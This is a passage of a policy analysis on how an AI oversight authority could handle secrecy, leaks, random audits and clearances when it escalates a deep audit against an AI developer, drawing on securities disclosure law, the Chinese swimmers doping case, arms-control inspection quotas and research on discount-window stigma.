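The bank CVB Financial had told investors there was no basis for "serious doubt" about its largest borrower's ability to repay. Its shares fell 22% after it disclosed an SEC subpoena about the loans, according to JD Supra. A month later it wrote off the loan, and the shares fell only slightly. An appeals court inferred that the earlier fall partly reflected investors' worries about the loans, which helped the shareholders link their losses to the bank's reassurance.

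An AI developer could make a similar mistake by telling investors that its models have passed every routine check. The statement could be true if the authority escalated because of an incident rather than a failed check, but investors would wrongly conclude that the authority was satisfied.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation instead requires a company that has had its securities admitted to an EU market to publish inside information as soon as possible. Inside information is precise, non-public information that would probably have a significant effect on the price of those securities, and an escalation against a large developer could qualify. The company may delay if immediate publication would harm its legitimate interests, its silence does not conflict with its latest public statement on the matter, and it can keep the information confidential.

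Since June 2026, such a company has had to publish only the final event of a drawn-out process, not the intermediate steps. It could argue that an escalation is an intermediate step, although that argument is untested for AI audits. Either way, it loses its permission to stay silent once the information leaks. A sufficiently accurate rumor can force it to publish, so it cannot count on answering a leak with "no comment".

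A company's disclosure rules depend on where its securities trade, regardless of where the authority is located. For example, if the EU's AI Office escalates against a developer listed only in New York, US law determines what the developer must tell its shareholders.

### A developer about to list its shares

A developer preparing to list its shares has less freedom to stay silent than one already listed. In the United States, its registration statement must describe its main risks and any material legal proceedings, including those it knows a government is contemplating. Buyers can sue the company over a material omission without proving that it meant to deceive them. An EU prospectus must cover actual or threatened government proceedings from the previous 12 months that may significantly affect the company's finances.

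A request for documents may not count as a legal proceeding, but it can make a risk warning misleading. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet over warnings that described a data-security problem as a possibility when it had already happened. A developer under a deep audit would risk the same complaint if it wrote that regulators "may" examine its models. Anthropic's filing, by contrast, listed the FTC inquiry.

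Suppose the hypothetical developer from the earlier estimate is eight weeks from listing when the authority escalates. If it discloses the audit and still raises $3 billion, a 7% discount costs its existing owners about $204 million. If it says nothing and the news comes out later, anyone who bought shares may sue. It could postpone the listing, but bankers and reporters who know the timetable would ask why.

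A privately held developer has more freedom to keep an investigation secret. According to JD Supra, a private company has no reason to disclose one if it isn't selling securities, its investors are locked in and its silence makes no other statement misleading. But its contracts may require it to notify investors or some customers.

The authority's confidentiality terms need an exception for disclosures that the law or an existing contract requires. Without one, a developer could have to choose between breaking the audit's rules and misleading its investors. The developer should have to show the authority the wording before making such a disclosure, if there is time.

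### The Chinese swimmers

Secrecy can also damage an authority that clears someone. Twenty-three Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a banned heart drug, at a national meet that ended on 3 January 2021. China's anti-doping agency concluded that they had swallowed it unknowingly, probably in food from their hotel kitchen, where investigators had found traces of the drug. The agency closed the cases in June without finding a violation.

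The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) and the international swimming federation could have appealed, but neither pursued the case. Several of the swimmers competed at the Tokyo Olympics that summer, and some won medals. The public heard nothing until April 2024, when The New York Times and the German broadcaster ARD reported the story. According to Hong Kong Free Press' *Chinese swimmers who competed in Tokyo Olympics failed doping tests* (2024), nearly half of the swimmers China sent to Tokyo were among the 23.

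WADA argued that the evidence pointed to contamination. The swimmers came from different clubs but had stayed in the same place, all had very low levels of the drug, and some went from negative to positive within hours. WADA said its rules gave it no basis for publishing anything because nobody had established a violation. Its general counsel, Ross Wenzel, added that an appeal would have meant 23 cases against athletes WADA accepted as innocent (Swimming World's *We Would Do Exactly the Same Thing*).

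The US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) called this a cover-up. USADA's *Response to WADA's Flawed FAQ Document* argues that low levels of the drug could equally be the last traces of deliberate doping weeks earlier, and that nobody had explained how the drug got into the kitchen. USADA pointed out that Wenzel had been one of the outside lawyers who advised WADA in 2021. USADA's chief executive, Travis Tygart, said the rules required a finding of a violation, disqualification and a public announcement even when an athlete could prove contamination (*Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart on Contamination Cases*).

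WADA replied that USADA had asked for a rule change so that no-fault cases would stay unpublished. USADA answered that it still published such cases while the existing rule stood. The two agencies largely agreed on whether publicity is fair to an innocent athlete, but disagreed about whether WADA could skip publication under the rules in force.

WADA commissioned Eric Cottier, a former judge and prosecutor, to review its conduct. In *Investigation Report*, Cottier (2024) found no favoritism toward China and considered the decision not to appeal reasonable, because WADA lacked a more probable explanation to offer a court. His scientific expert ruled out an effective dose during the meet but could neither confirm nor exclude contamination at the hotel.

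Cottier was more critical of the procedure. The Chinese agency had never formally notified the swimmers of their positive tests, which his legal expert called a fundamental violation of the rules. WADA had not objected. Its file consisted of many overlapping emails, with no minutes or formal record of the decision. WADA had told nobody, including the swimmers, that the case was closed.

A second review, World Aquatics' *Report of the Anti-Doping Audit Review Committee* (2024), found no mismanagement or cover-up by the swimming federation but concluded that the case had weakened athletes' trust. The federation had appointed the committee. Bill Bock, a member of the federation's standing anti-doping advisory body, asked why that body had not done the review (Deccan Herald's *World Aquatics did not mishandle Chinese doping cases, confirms audit*).

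USADA also objected to the decision itself, so secrecy does not explain all the distrust. An announcement in 2021 might have gone badly too. CODE Sports quotes an argument that such news on the eve of the Games would have caused a "media frenzy". But waiting only postponed the frenzy, and by 2024 WADA had to defend its own conduct as well as the swimmers'. WADA had been warned, because informants had alleged a cover-up in 2022 and 2023.

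Anti-doping officials have not settled on full publicity as the remedy. The World Aquatics committee leaned toward publishing every decision, including clearances, but wanted to consult athletes first. More than 600 athletes and athletes' commissions answered a WADA consultation, and most favored an exception for no-fault cases, according to WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide*.

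The final drafts of the new anti-doping rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027, would allow publication of a cleared or no-fault case without the athlete's consent in "other compelling circumstances" (Sport Resolutions' *WADA shares final drafts of the 2027 World Anti-Doping Code*). A damaging leak might qualify. An AI authority would need a similar power, because a confidentiality rule written to protect an innocent developer could otherwise stop the authority from defending that developer.

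### What to prepare before a leak

An AI authority can prepare most of its response to a leak before it escalates for the first time. It should start with a log of everyone who knows about an escalation, recording when they learned of it, what they learned and why they needed to know. The Market Abuse Regulation already requires companies to keep similar lists of people with inside information. The authority and the developer should each keep a log for their own side, including lawyers, outside experts and any other agencies they inform.

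An authority can use the log to see whose trading to restrict, whom to tell when the audit ends, and who might have leaked information. But using it to look for whistleblowers will discourage people from reporting the authority's own mistakes. When WADA announced an inquiry into the leak about the swimmers, USADA objected that WADA was pursuing the people who had exposed a cover-up. The rules for the log should therefore protect reports to courts, legislators and other bodies with a legal right to receive them.

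Everyone in the log should stop trading in the developer's shares, in related bets such as futures, and in other listed companies that the news could affect. In *Insider Trading and Undisclosed SEC Probes*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of their study, Blackburne and colleagues advise boards to either disclose an investigation or ban trading by those who know about it, as soon as the general counsel knows. A sudden company-wide ban would alert people who didn't know anything was wrong. The developer can avoid this by always requiring senior staff to get permission for each trade and refusing requests without giving a reason.

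The authority and the developer should also agree on a statement on the first day, while neither is under pressure from reporters. It could read: "The authority is conducting a deep audit of this developer. It has made no finding and expects to finish by 30 June." If the authority has a long enough record, it can also say how many earlier deep audits ended without a finding. The developer's lawyers should check that the statement is not a half-truth, since calling the audit "routine", for example, would be false.

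Much as the FCA does, the authority should release the statement only when a condition it has published in advance is met, such as the developer or another public body confirming the audit. Until then, it should refuse to comment on any rumor, true or false.

That is hard to do when a false rumor is hurting an innocent developer and one sentence from the authority would end it. But if the authority denies false rumors, its refusal to deny a rumor suggests that the rumor is true. Suppose reporters ask about all 4,000 parties in the earlier example. The authority says "no comment" about the 350 it has escalated against, and denies some of the false rumors about the other 3,650.

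| Share of false rumors the authority denies | Chance that "no comment" means an escalation | Chance that the party is in violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.75% | 5% |
| Half | 16% | 8.3% |
| 90% | 49% | 23% |
| All | 100% | 46% |

Reporters learn nothing from a "no comment" if the authority never issues denials, but if it denies every false rumor, they can infer that any rumor it won't comment on is true.

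Developers can undermine the policy too. If those not under escalation freely say so, a developer that declines to answer reveals that it is under escalation, whatever the authority does. The authority could require every audited party to stay silent about escalations from its first routine check, with the same exception for disclosures that the law requires. None of the five developers that Euractiv contacted in August replied immediately, so their silence did not single anyone out.

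The authority should set an end date for secrecy, such as six months after the escalation. By that date it must publish the outcome, announce that the audit is continuing, or obtain one extension, with written reasons, from someone outside the audit team. Without an end date, secrecy can easily become permanent, as it did for more than half of the SEC investigations of listed companies.

The authority should set the publication date before it knows the result and keep to it even if the audit ends early. If it published clearances at once and held back findings, each week of silence would look worse for the developer. If there is a good reason to keep a clearance confidential after that date, the authority should still write down its reasons, have an outsider review them, and send a closing notice to the developer and everyone else in the log.

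## Making escalation less revealing

Confidentiality protects an innocent party only until someone reveals the audit. An authority can also leave deep audits visible but make each one less alarming by ensuring that innocent parties often undergo them.

### Adding random audits

In the example of 4,000 parties, the authority escalates against 350, of which 160 are violators, so a party under deep audit has a 46% chance of being a violator. Suppose the authority also gives the same deep audit to a random 10% of the 3,650 parties that did not trip the trigger. This adds 365 audits, only four of which reach a violator. Violators now account for 164 of 715 deep audits, so the chance falls to about 23%. The number of deep audits rises from about 9 to 18 per 100 parties.

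The table shows the effect of other rates. The last column assumes, as before, that each party has one large customer, who cancels once the risk of violation passes 20%.

| Share of other parties audited at random | Deep audits per 100 parties | Chance of violation after a deep audit | Violators who escape a deep audit | Innocent parties that lose their customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 46% | 40 | 190 |
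| 10% | 18 | 23% | 36 | 551 |
| 20% | 27 | 16% | 32 | 0 |
| 50% | 54 | 8% | 20 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 5% | 0 | 0 |

At a rate of 10%, the lottery makes things worse, because a 23% risk is still enough to make customers cancel and almost three times as many innocent parties now face those cancellations. Customers stay only once the rate exceeds about 13%. An authority that cannot audit at that rate may do less harm by running no random audits.

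Random audits also blur information that, on average, helps innocent parties. At a 10% random audit rate, the average assessed risk of compliant parties rises from 3.3% to 4.3%, while that of violators falls from 37% to 19%. Random audits therefore work like insurance for innocent parties, who are slightly worse off as a group but lose less if they are audited.

None of this helps if observers haven't heard of the lottery, because they will still infer 46%. Observers who know about it but ignore the base rate and start from even odds will lower their estimate only from 94% to 85%. Publishing how past deep audits ended, as suggested earlier, would help both groups.

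The lottery takes an average of 91 deep audits to find one violator, compared with 2.2 for the trigger. An authority with capacity for only 350 deep audits could use the stricter trigger described earlier to select 119 cases and choose the other 231 at random. Being audited would then imply about a 30% chance of violation, but the audits would reach 106 violators instead of 160.

Each random audit also exposes secrets. If every deep audit carries a 1% chance that someone copies the model, the 10% lottery raises the expected number of thefts from 3.5 to about 7, and nearly all the additional victims are innocent.

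In an industry with eight leading developers, a 10% lottery would produce less than one random audit per round on average. Giving every developer a deep audit on a fixed schedule would be simpler, and being audited would reveal nothing about any of them.

### Hiding which audits are random

The calculation holds only if observers cannot tell random audits from triggered ones. Suppose random audits end after four weeks and triggered ones take twelve. For the first four weeks, a deep audit implies a 23% chance of violation. In the fifth week, every audit still running is triggered, so the chance returns to 46% and the lottery has only delayed the harm to innocent parties by a month.

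The authority therefore has to give random audits the same staff, access and length as triggered ones. If it extends some triggered audits, it has to extend some random ones too, even though it has nothing left to look for in them.

Timing is harder to disguise. With a 10% yearly lottery, a given developer has about a one in 500 chance of a random audit starting in any particular week. If a deep audit starts the week after newspapers report an accident at that developer, few people will believe it is random. The authority could start all deep audits on four fixed dates a year, but a triggered audit would then wait more than six weeks on average. Urgent cases can't wait that long, so their timing would still suggest that something triggered them.

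The audited party also must not know whether its audit is random. A developer that knows its audit is random will tell its customers, and a developer that says nothing will then look guilty, just as the authority's "no comment" looks like confirmation if it usually denies false rumors. But an innocent developer that doesn't know what the authority is worried about cannot explain a harmless anomaly. The authority can reduce this problem by asking every party under a deep audit the same broad questions, including questions about odd test results.

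The EU's AI Office also probably could not select providers at random, because the law requires it to have specific grounds to evaluate a model.

### Inspection quotas

Arms control has made intrusive inspections ordinary by requiring each state to accept a quota of them. NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 1990 to limit tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. Its *Protocol on Inspection* set each state's yearly quota, which was eventually 15% of the military units and sites where the state kept such weapons. A state with 200 of these units and sites had to accept up to 30 inspections a year.

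The inspecting state gave at least 36 hours' notice. The notice listed the inspectors' names, their point of entry and the language they would use, but did not have to give a reason for the visit. The inspectors named the site only after they arrived. The host had to send a copy of the notice to all the other members at once, so the system did not depend on keeping inspections secret from them.

States could also demand a challenge inspection of an area of up to 65 square kilometers outside the declared sites. The host with 200 units and sites had to accept about seven of these a year as part of its 30. The notice specified whether the first inspection would be a challenge inspection, so the other members could tell the two kinds apart. But the notice gave no reason for a challenge inspection either, and even the smallest state had to accept one a year.

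Other rules protected the host. It could restrict access to "sensitive points", and it did not have to accept more than half its quota of inspections from any one state. Nobody could publish what the inspectors learned without the inspecting state's consent.

A quota dilutes suspicion less than a lottery does, because the inspecting state chooses where to go. A host that receives three visits to the same base can guess that someone is worried about that base. Quotas also limit the inspectors, who may have used up their visits by the time new evidence appears.

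The Vienna Document, a broader agreement on military transparency in Europe and beyond, has a simpler quota. Each state accepts up to three inspections of its military sites a year, according to the OSCE, the security organization that oversees the agreement. *Vienna Document*, an encyclopedia article, gives an average of 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year from 1992 to 2012. Inspections became common, but these figures don't measure how much suspicion each one aroused.

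Quotas did not last once relations broke down. Russia withdrew from the conventional forces treaty in 2023. It has blocked regular updates to the Vienna Document since 2016, according to the German Federal Foreign Office. Since the invasion of Ukraine, the policy of EU and NATO members has ruled out military inspections in Russia and Belarus (Graef, 2025).

An AI agreement could apply a percentage quota to data centers, since a large state has many. A developer may have only one or two frontier models, so a minimum of one deep audit a year would make more sense for those models.

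### Questioning a whole group

An authority can hide one suspect by questioning everyone, much as the European Commission's first requests for information went to more than 30 companies. Suppose an authority oversees eight developers and escalates against all eight whenever at least one trips the hypothetical trigger. An observer who knows this policy will raise their estimate of each developer's chance of violation from 5% to 8.6%, compared with 46% for a developer singled out. Sending eight questionnaires takes little more work than sending one, but reading the code of eight developers could overwhelm a small office.

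The US government used a similar approach in the financial crisis. *Bailout Stigma* (Che, Choe and Rhee, 2022) recounts that in October 2008, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson "compelled" the heads of the nine largest banks to join a rescue program together, so that joining would not mark any of them as weak.

Banks provide the closest evidence on whether such methods work. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs a lending facility called the discount window for banks that are short of cash. A sound bank may need a loan for harmless reasons, but other banks and investors may take the loan as a sign of trouble, so many banks avoid the window even when it is the cheapest source of money.

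In December 2007 the Federal Reserve began to auction loans as an alternative to borrowing from its discount window. The same banks could borrow against the same collateral, and the Federal Reserve kept borrowers' names confidential in both cases. But in the auctions, banks bid at the same time every two weeks and received the money three days later, so a bid did not suggest that a bank needed money urgently. A fully subscribed auction also had at least ten winners. Banks used the auctions heavily from the start.

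Banks even paid extra to borrow through the auction instead of the discount window. A bank that lost an auction could still borrow from the window, so it had no financial reason to bid above the window's rate. *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues, 2011) found that more than half of the bidders bid above it. On average, banks were willing to pay about 0.44 percentage points more to avoid the window, and 1.26 points more after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. On a 28-day loan of $1 billion, 0.44 points comes to about $340,000.

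The auctions are good evidence that acting as a group on a fixed schedule weakens a signal. Two other findings are less encouraging. Banks outside New York avoided the window more than New York banks did, probably because the Federal Reserve published weekly totals by district and a lone borrower in a quiet district was easy to identify. A leading AI developer is similarly easy to identify. Banks also did not become more willing to use the window after more of their peers had used it.

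In 2020 the eight largest US banks borrowed together from the Federal Reserve's discount window to "break the stigma", but the effect did not last. Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar (2024), in *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis*, found that from mid-2022, before the bank failures of 2023, banks were again paying more to borrow from other lenders than the window charged, and that many still did so a year after the failures. Yet banks that borrowed from the window were less likely to fail than a typical bank, so the suspicion they feared would have been mostly mistaken.

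Scott, in a statement for the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, objects that banks may have had other reasons to pay more, in particular that they must put up collateral at the window but not when they borrow from each other. Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar reply that private lenders would not accept most of this collateral, so pledging it costs a bank little. They also found stigma in other loan markets.

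### Laboratory tests of random borrowing

In laboratory research for *Overcoming Discount Window Stigma* (2020), the economists Olivier Armantier and Charles Holt found that cheaper loans and a lower chance of discovery did little to reduce stigma, but that requiring banks to borrow at random times could prevent it. In a follow-up, *Discount Window Stigma with Random Borrowing* (2023), they found that random borrowing still protected against stigma in a simulated financial crisis.

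Curing stigma that already exists is harder. In *Can Discount Window Stigma Be Cured?*, Armantier and Holt (2024) had six people play banks and six play investors in each session. Half of the banks were healthy, a sixth were solvent but short of cash, and a third were insolvent. A bank short of cash could borrow from the discount window at a cost of 20 or from another lender at a cost of 40. But an investor might find out about a discount window loan and then refuse to fund the bank.

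In the first 15 rounds, the players learned to avoid the window. Armantier and Holt then tried one of three cures for another 15 rounds.

| Cure | Share of cash-short banks choosing the window before the cure | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| One bank in six has to borrow, chosen at random | 22% | 44% |
| One bank in three has to borrow, chosen at random | 25% | 57% |
| Loans from the window are free | 19% | 63% |

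When the first of these rules applied from the start of the game, more than 75% used the window. Even when loans were free, which made borrowing a bank's best choice whatever the others did, more than a third of cash-short banks avoided the window.

These figures measure how willing banks were to borrow. A developer does not choose whether an authority escalates, so the investors' behavior is more relevant to an audit. When one bank in six had to borrow, investors did not become reliably more willing to fund a bank they had seen borrow. When one in three had to, the share of investors willing to fund such a bank rose from 14% to 35%, but the statistical evidence for that rise is weak.

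Much of this follows from the numbers. An investor gained from funding a bank only if it was at least 50% likely to be solvent. If one bank in six has to borrow and all the other cash-short banks choose to, only 43% of the borrowers are solvent. As with the 10% audit lottery, there are too few innocent cases to meet the observers' threshold.

The players had little at stake, earning around $26 plus a $7 show-up fee. The design also ensured that investors could not tell required loans from voluntary ones, which a real authority would have to work hard to achieve.

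The results still favor starting random audits before the first escalation. If an authority begins them only after a few damaging cases, observers may have already made up their minds. In the journal version of *Can Discount Window Stigma Be Cured?*, Armantier and Holt report that adding a new lending facility can help where repairing the old one fails. Liberty Street Economics' *Can Discount Window Stigma Be Cured?* (2024), a summary of the research by Armantier, suggests that random borrowing could protect a facility the Federal Reserve introduced in 2021.

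### Secrecy in the model of bailout stigma

Che and colleagues ask how much a government should reveal about the firms it rescues. In their model, firms need cash in each of two periods and raise it by selling assets whose quality only they know. In the first period, the government offers to buy assets for more than the market would pay. Weak firms are the most eager to accept, so buyers in the second period pay less for assets from firms that took the offer.

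In one possible outcome, some fairly strong firms accept the government's money and then stay out of the market to avoid the low prices, and the second-period market shrinks below what it would have been without any rescue. In the other, the offer is so generous that refusing it is a convincing sign of strength, so strong firms refuse, wait, and sell at a good price in the second period. Total investment is then the same as if the government had kept every recipient's name secret.

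In Che and colleagues' model, no disclosure policy does better than total secrecy, but that result does not carry over well to AI audits. They assume that every investment is worth making, whichever firm makes it, so society loses nothing when buyers cannot tell firms apart. A hospital, however, is worse off if it cannot tell a dangerous AI model from a safe one. Secrecy is also hard to maintain. Deutsche Bank borrowed from the discount window in August 2007, and the Financial Times reported the loan one business day later.

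Another finding, more useful to a designer, is that offering several rescue programs to the same firms does worse than offering one, because each firm's choice reveals how strong it is. In an audit, the authority makes the choice, but observers can also learn from it. If there are five grades of deep audit, observers who learn the grade can tell how worried the authority is. A single grade would reveal less, but a party with a minor anomaly would also have to go through the full procedure.

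### Neutral names and invitations

The IAEA can use the same kind of visit for both routine and suspicious cases. Many states have signed an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors "complementary access" to places outside their regular inspections, usually with 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can use it to check selected sites for undeclared activities or to resolve a question about a state's declarations. The state knows which purpose a visit serves, because the notice must give the reason, but an outsider who hears of the visit can't tell. A special inspection has no comparable routine use, so news of one reveals more.

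The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) offers technical assistance visits. Britain requested one in 2018 after the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent and blamed nobody in its published summary. But its experts worked in Britain and never inspected Russia, which Britain had already accused in public. The visit is therefore a better model for collecting evidence from a victim than for examining a suspect.

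A neutral name does not stay neutral if the authority uses it only for suspects. Before 2003, a bank had to convince the Federal Reserve that it had run out of other options before it could borrow from the discount window. The Federal Reserve then introduced "primary credit", a "no questions asked" loan for sound banks, and in 2007 it said that borrowing would count as a sign of strength. Few banks borrowed. The old suspicion persisted even though the Federal Reserve had changed the lending terms as well as the name.

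The inspected party can also weaken the signal by inviting the inspection. The Vienna Document encourages states to host voluntary visits to dispel concerns, and Ukraine has done so. Romania once invited the IAEA to carry out a special inspection.

However, invitations can make the parties that don't send them look worse. Suppose 5% of parties are in violation, half of the compliant parties publicly invite a deep audit, and no violator does. The chance that a party that hasn't invited an audit is in violation rises to 9.5%, although most such parties are innocent. More of them will then feel they have to invite one, including small developers that can barely afford the work. A violator may also invite one if it has had time to hide the evidence.

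### Standing access

An authority with permanent access to a developer's systems could deepen an audit without any visible change. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at operating nuclear power plants, so nobody outside notices when an inspector examines a pump more closely. Similarly, an AI authority could run a fixed number of tests on a developer's models every week over a secure connection. After a trigger, it would replace some of the usual tests with more thorough ones and keep the total the same.

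If the developer could not see which tests the authority ran, its staff would not know about the escalation. They could not leak it or sell shares because of it, and the company could not mislead investors by failing to disclose it. The escalation would stay secret until the authority needed to interview employees, visit a data center or shut down a computing cluster.

But thieves can attack a permanent connection at any time. The developer also has to trust the authority not to copy the developer's methods or search for anything outside its mandate, and the developer can't challenge an investigation it doesn't know about. An independent body could keep a sealed record of every test and open it after a fixed period. That would eventually expose abuse, though it could not undo the theft of a model.

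Rival states are unlikely to accept such an arrangement, because neither could tell the other's inspectors from its spies. They might accept a list of tests that both sides had written in advance, each with a yes-or-no output. The authority could choose tests from the list without saying which it had run. This would let it look more closely at a suspected violation without revealing that it was doing so, but only if someone had thought of that violation when writing the list. Otherwise, it would have to escalate openly.

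## Clearing a party that was wrongly suspected

If a deep audit ends without finding a violation, the authority can issue a clearance, a formal statement of that result. A clearance lowers suspicion, but often not to its level before the escalation.

Suppose the deep audit catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of compliant parties. These figures are invented, like the others in the example of 4,000 parties. The authority escalates against 160 violators and 190 compliant parties, and the deep audit clears 16 of the violators and about 186 of the compliant parties. A cleared party therefore has a 16 in 202 chance of being in violation, or about 8%, compared with 5% before any check.

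### How good the audit has to be

To undo an escalation that multiplied the odds of violation by 16, a clean result has to divide them by 16, which means that a compliant party must be 16 times as likely to pass as a violator. Compliant parties pass 98% of the time. If the audit misses a share m of violators, the condition is

m / 0.98 = 1 / 16, so m ≈ 0.061

The audit therefore has to catch about 94% of violators, whatever an observer believed at the start. An investor might put the chance that a developer is in violation at 20% before the escalation and 80% after it. A clean result would lower that estimate to 29% if the audit catches 90% of violators, and back to 20% if it catches 94%.

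Even then, the party looks less safe than its competitors. Parties that the authority left alone have a 1.1% chance of violation, and the deep audit would have to catch almost 99% of violations to bring a cleared party down to that level.

The table shows the chance that a cleared party is in violation, with the original trigger and with the stricter one described earlier. The stricter trigger fires for 50% of violators and 0.5% of compliant parties.

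| Violations the deep audit catches | Original trigger | Stricter trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 26% | 68% |
| 80% | 15% | 52% |
| 90% | 8% | 35% |
| 94% | 5% | 24% |
| 99% | 0.9% | 5% |

An authority that escalates only on strong evidence therefore needs a much better deep audit to clear the few innocent parties it investigates. If customers stay away when the risk of a violation is above 20%, a clean result is enough to bring them back under the original trigger if the audit catches 71% of violations, but under the stricter trigger the audit has to catch more than 95%.

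Observers who ignore the base rate are harder to reassure. An observer who started at even odds and moved to 94% after the escalation will still put the chance of a violation at 62% after a clean result from the 90% audit. This may partly explain the gap that Solomon and Soltes found among companies the SEC never charged.

### Closing the case

A party gets this benefit only after the authority closes the case. The European Commission's procedural rules require it to close formal proceedings by a decision once it finds no grounds for a fine. The Commission can reopen them, for instance if it relied on incomplete or misleading information, if the provider breaks its commitments, or if the model's systemic risk changes significantly. Some power to reopen is reasonable, because developers keep changing their models and a clearance covers only what the evaluators saw. But the list of grounds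 is not exhaustive, so a provider can't be sure that its case will stay closed.

The duty to close also begins only with formal proceedings. If the Commission evaluates a model without opening proceedings and then drops the matter, the rules do not require it to tell the provider. The rules also set no deadline for closing. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, but this period restarts whenever it requests documents, asks for access to a model, invites the provider to a structured dialogue or opens proceedings. The final limit is ten years, plus any time the case spends in court.

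The US SEC has long faced complaints about cases that never end. The SEC (2026) reported closing 1,095 matters without action in fiscal year 2025 and filing 303 standalone enforcement actions. It had not previously disclosed how many matters it closed this way, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026). Rebecca Fike, a former SEC enforcement lawyer, said in InvestmentNews' *What should advisors take away from the pivot in SEC enforcement focus?* (2026) that defense lawyers and the industry had requested such figures for years.

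The 1,095 closures are not a count of innocent parties, because the SEC described them as matters involving "potentially violative conduct" and its new leadership was moving away from legal theories that its predecessors had favored. Still, an AI authority could publish a similar yearly count to provide the record of past escalations suggested earlier without naming anybody.

Charles Cannon, a securities lawyer formerly in the SEC's enforcement division, attributes the delays to officials' incentives in *Regulation by Delay and the SEC's Unfinished Wells Reform* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). An official who closes a case gives up the chance to bring it later and may face criticism if new evidence turns up. The official loses almost nothing by leaving it open, while the company struggles to get loans, insurance and staff. Jenkins (2026) adds in *Enforcement* that individuals suffer too, because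 their careers depend on the outcome. In an AI audit, these could be the engineers who trained the model.

Cannon's evidence is weaker than his argument. In his one example, about retirement accounts holding precious metals, SEC staff sent Wells notices (warnings that they plan to recommend charges) in late 2025, less than a year before he wrote. ThinkAdvisor's *The Endless Wells Notice Limbo* (2026) describes a precious-metals case in which subpoenas to banks continued for years after the notice, but if it is the same case, the dates conflict. SEC investigations lasted more than three years on average in the study of undisclosed cases, which is better evidence of delay.

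US law already requires SEC staff, within 180 days of a written Wells notice, to file an action or tell the agency's enforcement director that they do not intend to. Courts have treated this rule as an internal instruction, and ThinkAdvisor's *Court Rules There’s No 180-Day Limit on SEC Investigations* (2015) reported a ruling that it does not limit how long an investigation can last. Cannon proposes a presumption that within 180 days of a party's response, the staff must recommend charges, close the case or get senior officials to approve an extension.

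An AI authority's deadline will do better only if missing it has a consequence. For example, a case could close automatically when time runs out, and the authority would need new evidence to reopen it. A violator might try to stall until the deadline, so the clock should stop whenever the party is late in providing documents or access.

### Saying what the audit tested

Under a rule reprinted by the SEC (2013), a notice that the SEC has closed an investigation "must in no way be construed as indicating that the party has been exonerated". But when the SEC dropped its investigation of David Sokol, a former Berkshire Hathaway executive, his lawyer said that Sokol had been "completely cleared", according to Compliance Week.

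The calculation supports some of the SEC's caution, since a clean result does not prove innocence. But outsiders cannot judge how much suspicion should remain if they learn only that the case is over. A more useful clearance would state the model version the auditors examined, the violations they looked for, the access they had, anything they could not check, and how often their methods catch a violation.

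An authority could estimate that last figure by planting violations in test models and seeing how many its auditors find. If they found 49 out of 49, it could be 95% confident that they catch more than 94% of violations of that kind. Real violators hide their work, though, so the detection rate in real audits would probably be lower.

The authority should also explain what set off the trigger, if it can. If it finds that the alarming result came from a fault in its own test that could have affected any party, the result is no longer evidence against this one. The chance of violation returns to 5%, and the clean deep audit lowers it to about 0.5%. An audit that catches 90% of violations can reassure observers more with an explanation than one that catches 99% without one. In the Yinhe case, nobody established why the intelligence had been wrong, and some American officials went on believing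 it.

### Publishing the clearance and returning the data

Publishing a clean result helps a party if people already know about the escalation, because it lowers their estimate of the chance of a violation from 46% to 8%. If the audit has stayed secret, publication can hurt the party, because someone who had put the chance at 5% learns of both the escalation and the clean result and raises the estimate to 8%. A party whose audit never leaked is better off if the authority says nothing, unless the audit catches more than 94% of violations.

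The party should therefore be able to choose whether its clearance is published. The authority should keep a full record and include the case in its yearly count either way. If the escalation is already public, the choice means little, because a party that doesn't publish its clearance will look as if it never received one. If the audit leaks later, the authority should still be free to publish the clearance, as the case of the Chinese swimmers suggests.

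A published clearance also has to be prominent enough to offset the original news. A European Commission official named Giraudy won €15,000 in damages over the publicity around an anti-fraud investigation that cleared him. The EU's Civil Service Tribunal held that a few supportive remarks by spokespeople to the press did not make up for the bad publicity, according to Agence Europe's *Civil Service Tribunal awards damages to an official for emotional stress*. An authority that announced an escalation in a press release should announce the clearance in one too.

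People other than the suspect also need to hear that a case is over. Since February 2026 the SEC has encouraged its staff to send closing notices to anyone who handed over a significant amount of material, as well as to the suspects (Morgan Lewis, *US Securities and Exchange Commission Announces Important Revisions to Enforcement Manual*, 2026). The law firm Davis Polk notes that once a company knows a case is over, it can more comfortably stop preserving every document that might be relevant, a burden that can last for years.

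After an AI audit, the authority may hold a copy of the developer's model, which is much more valuable than documents. The AI Act requires authorities to delete data they no longer need, and the Commission's procedural rules extend this duty to outside experts. But an authority that can reopen a case has a reason to keep the evidence. As a compromise, it could delete its copy of the model and keep only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model file. An altered file would give a different code. The developer would store the model for a fixed period. If the case reopened, the authority could use the hash to confirm that the developer had handed over the same model.

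Deletion can't remove what inspectors remember, and the developer can't be certain that nobody made another copy. Inspecting the model on the developer's own machines avoids much of this problem because there is less to return or delete afterward.

### Costs and damages

The Commission's procedural rules do not provide for reimbursing a provider that the Commission clears. Suppose a deep audit costs a party $2 million in lawyers and staff time. Reimbursing all 202 cleared parties would then cost $404 million, an average of about $101,000 per audited party across all 4,000. Roughly $32 million of that would go to the 16 violators that the deep audit missed, so the authority should be able to recover a reimbursement if it later reopens a case and finds a violation.

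A fixed payment for direct costs is more practical than covering the damage to reputation, which would be far more expensive. At $372 million per cleared party, the middle estimate for the hypothetical developer, each of the 4,000 parties would have to contribute almost $19 million. The parties would also keep arguing about whether a customer left because of the audit.

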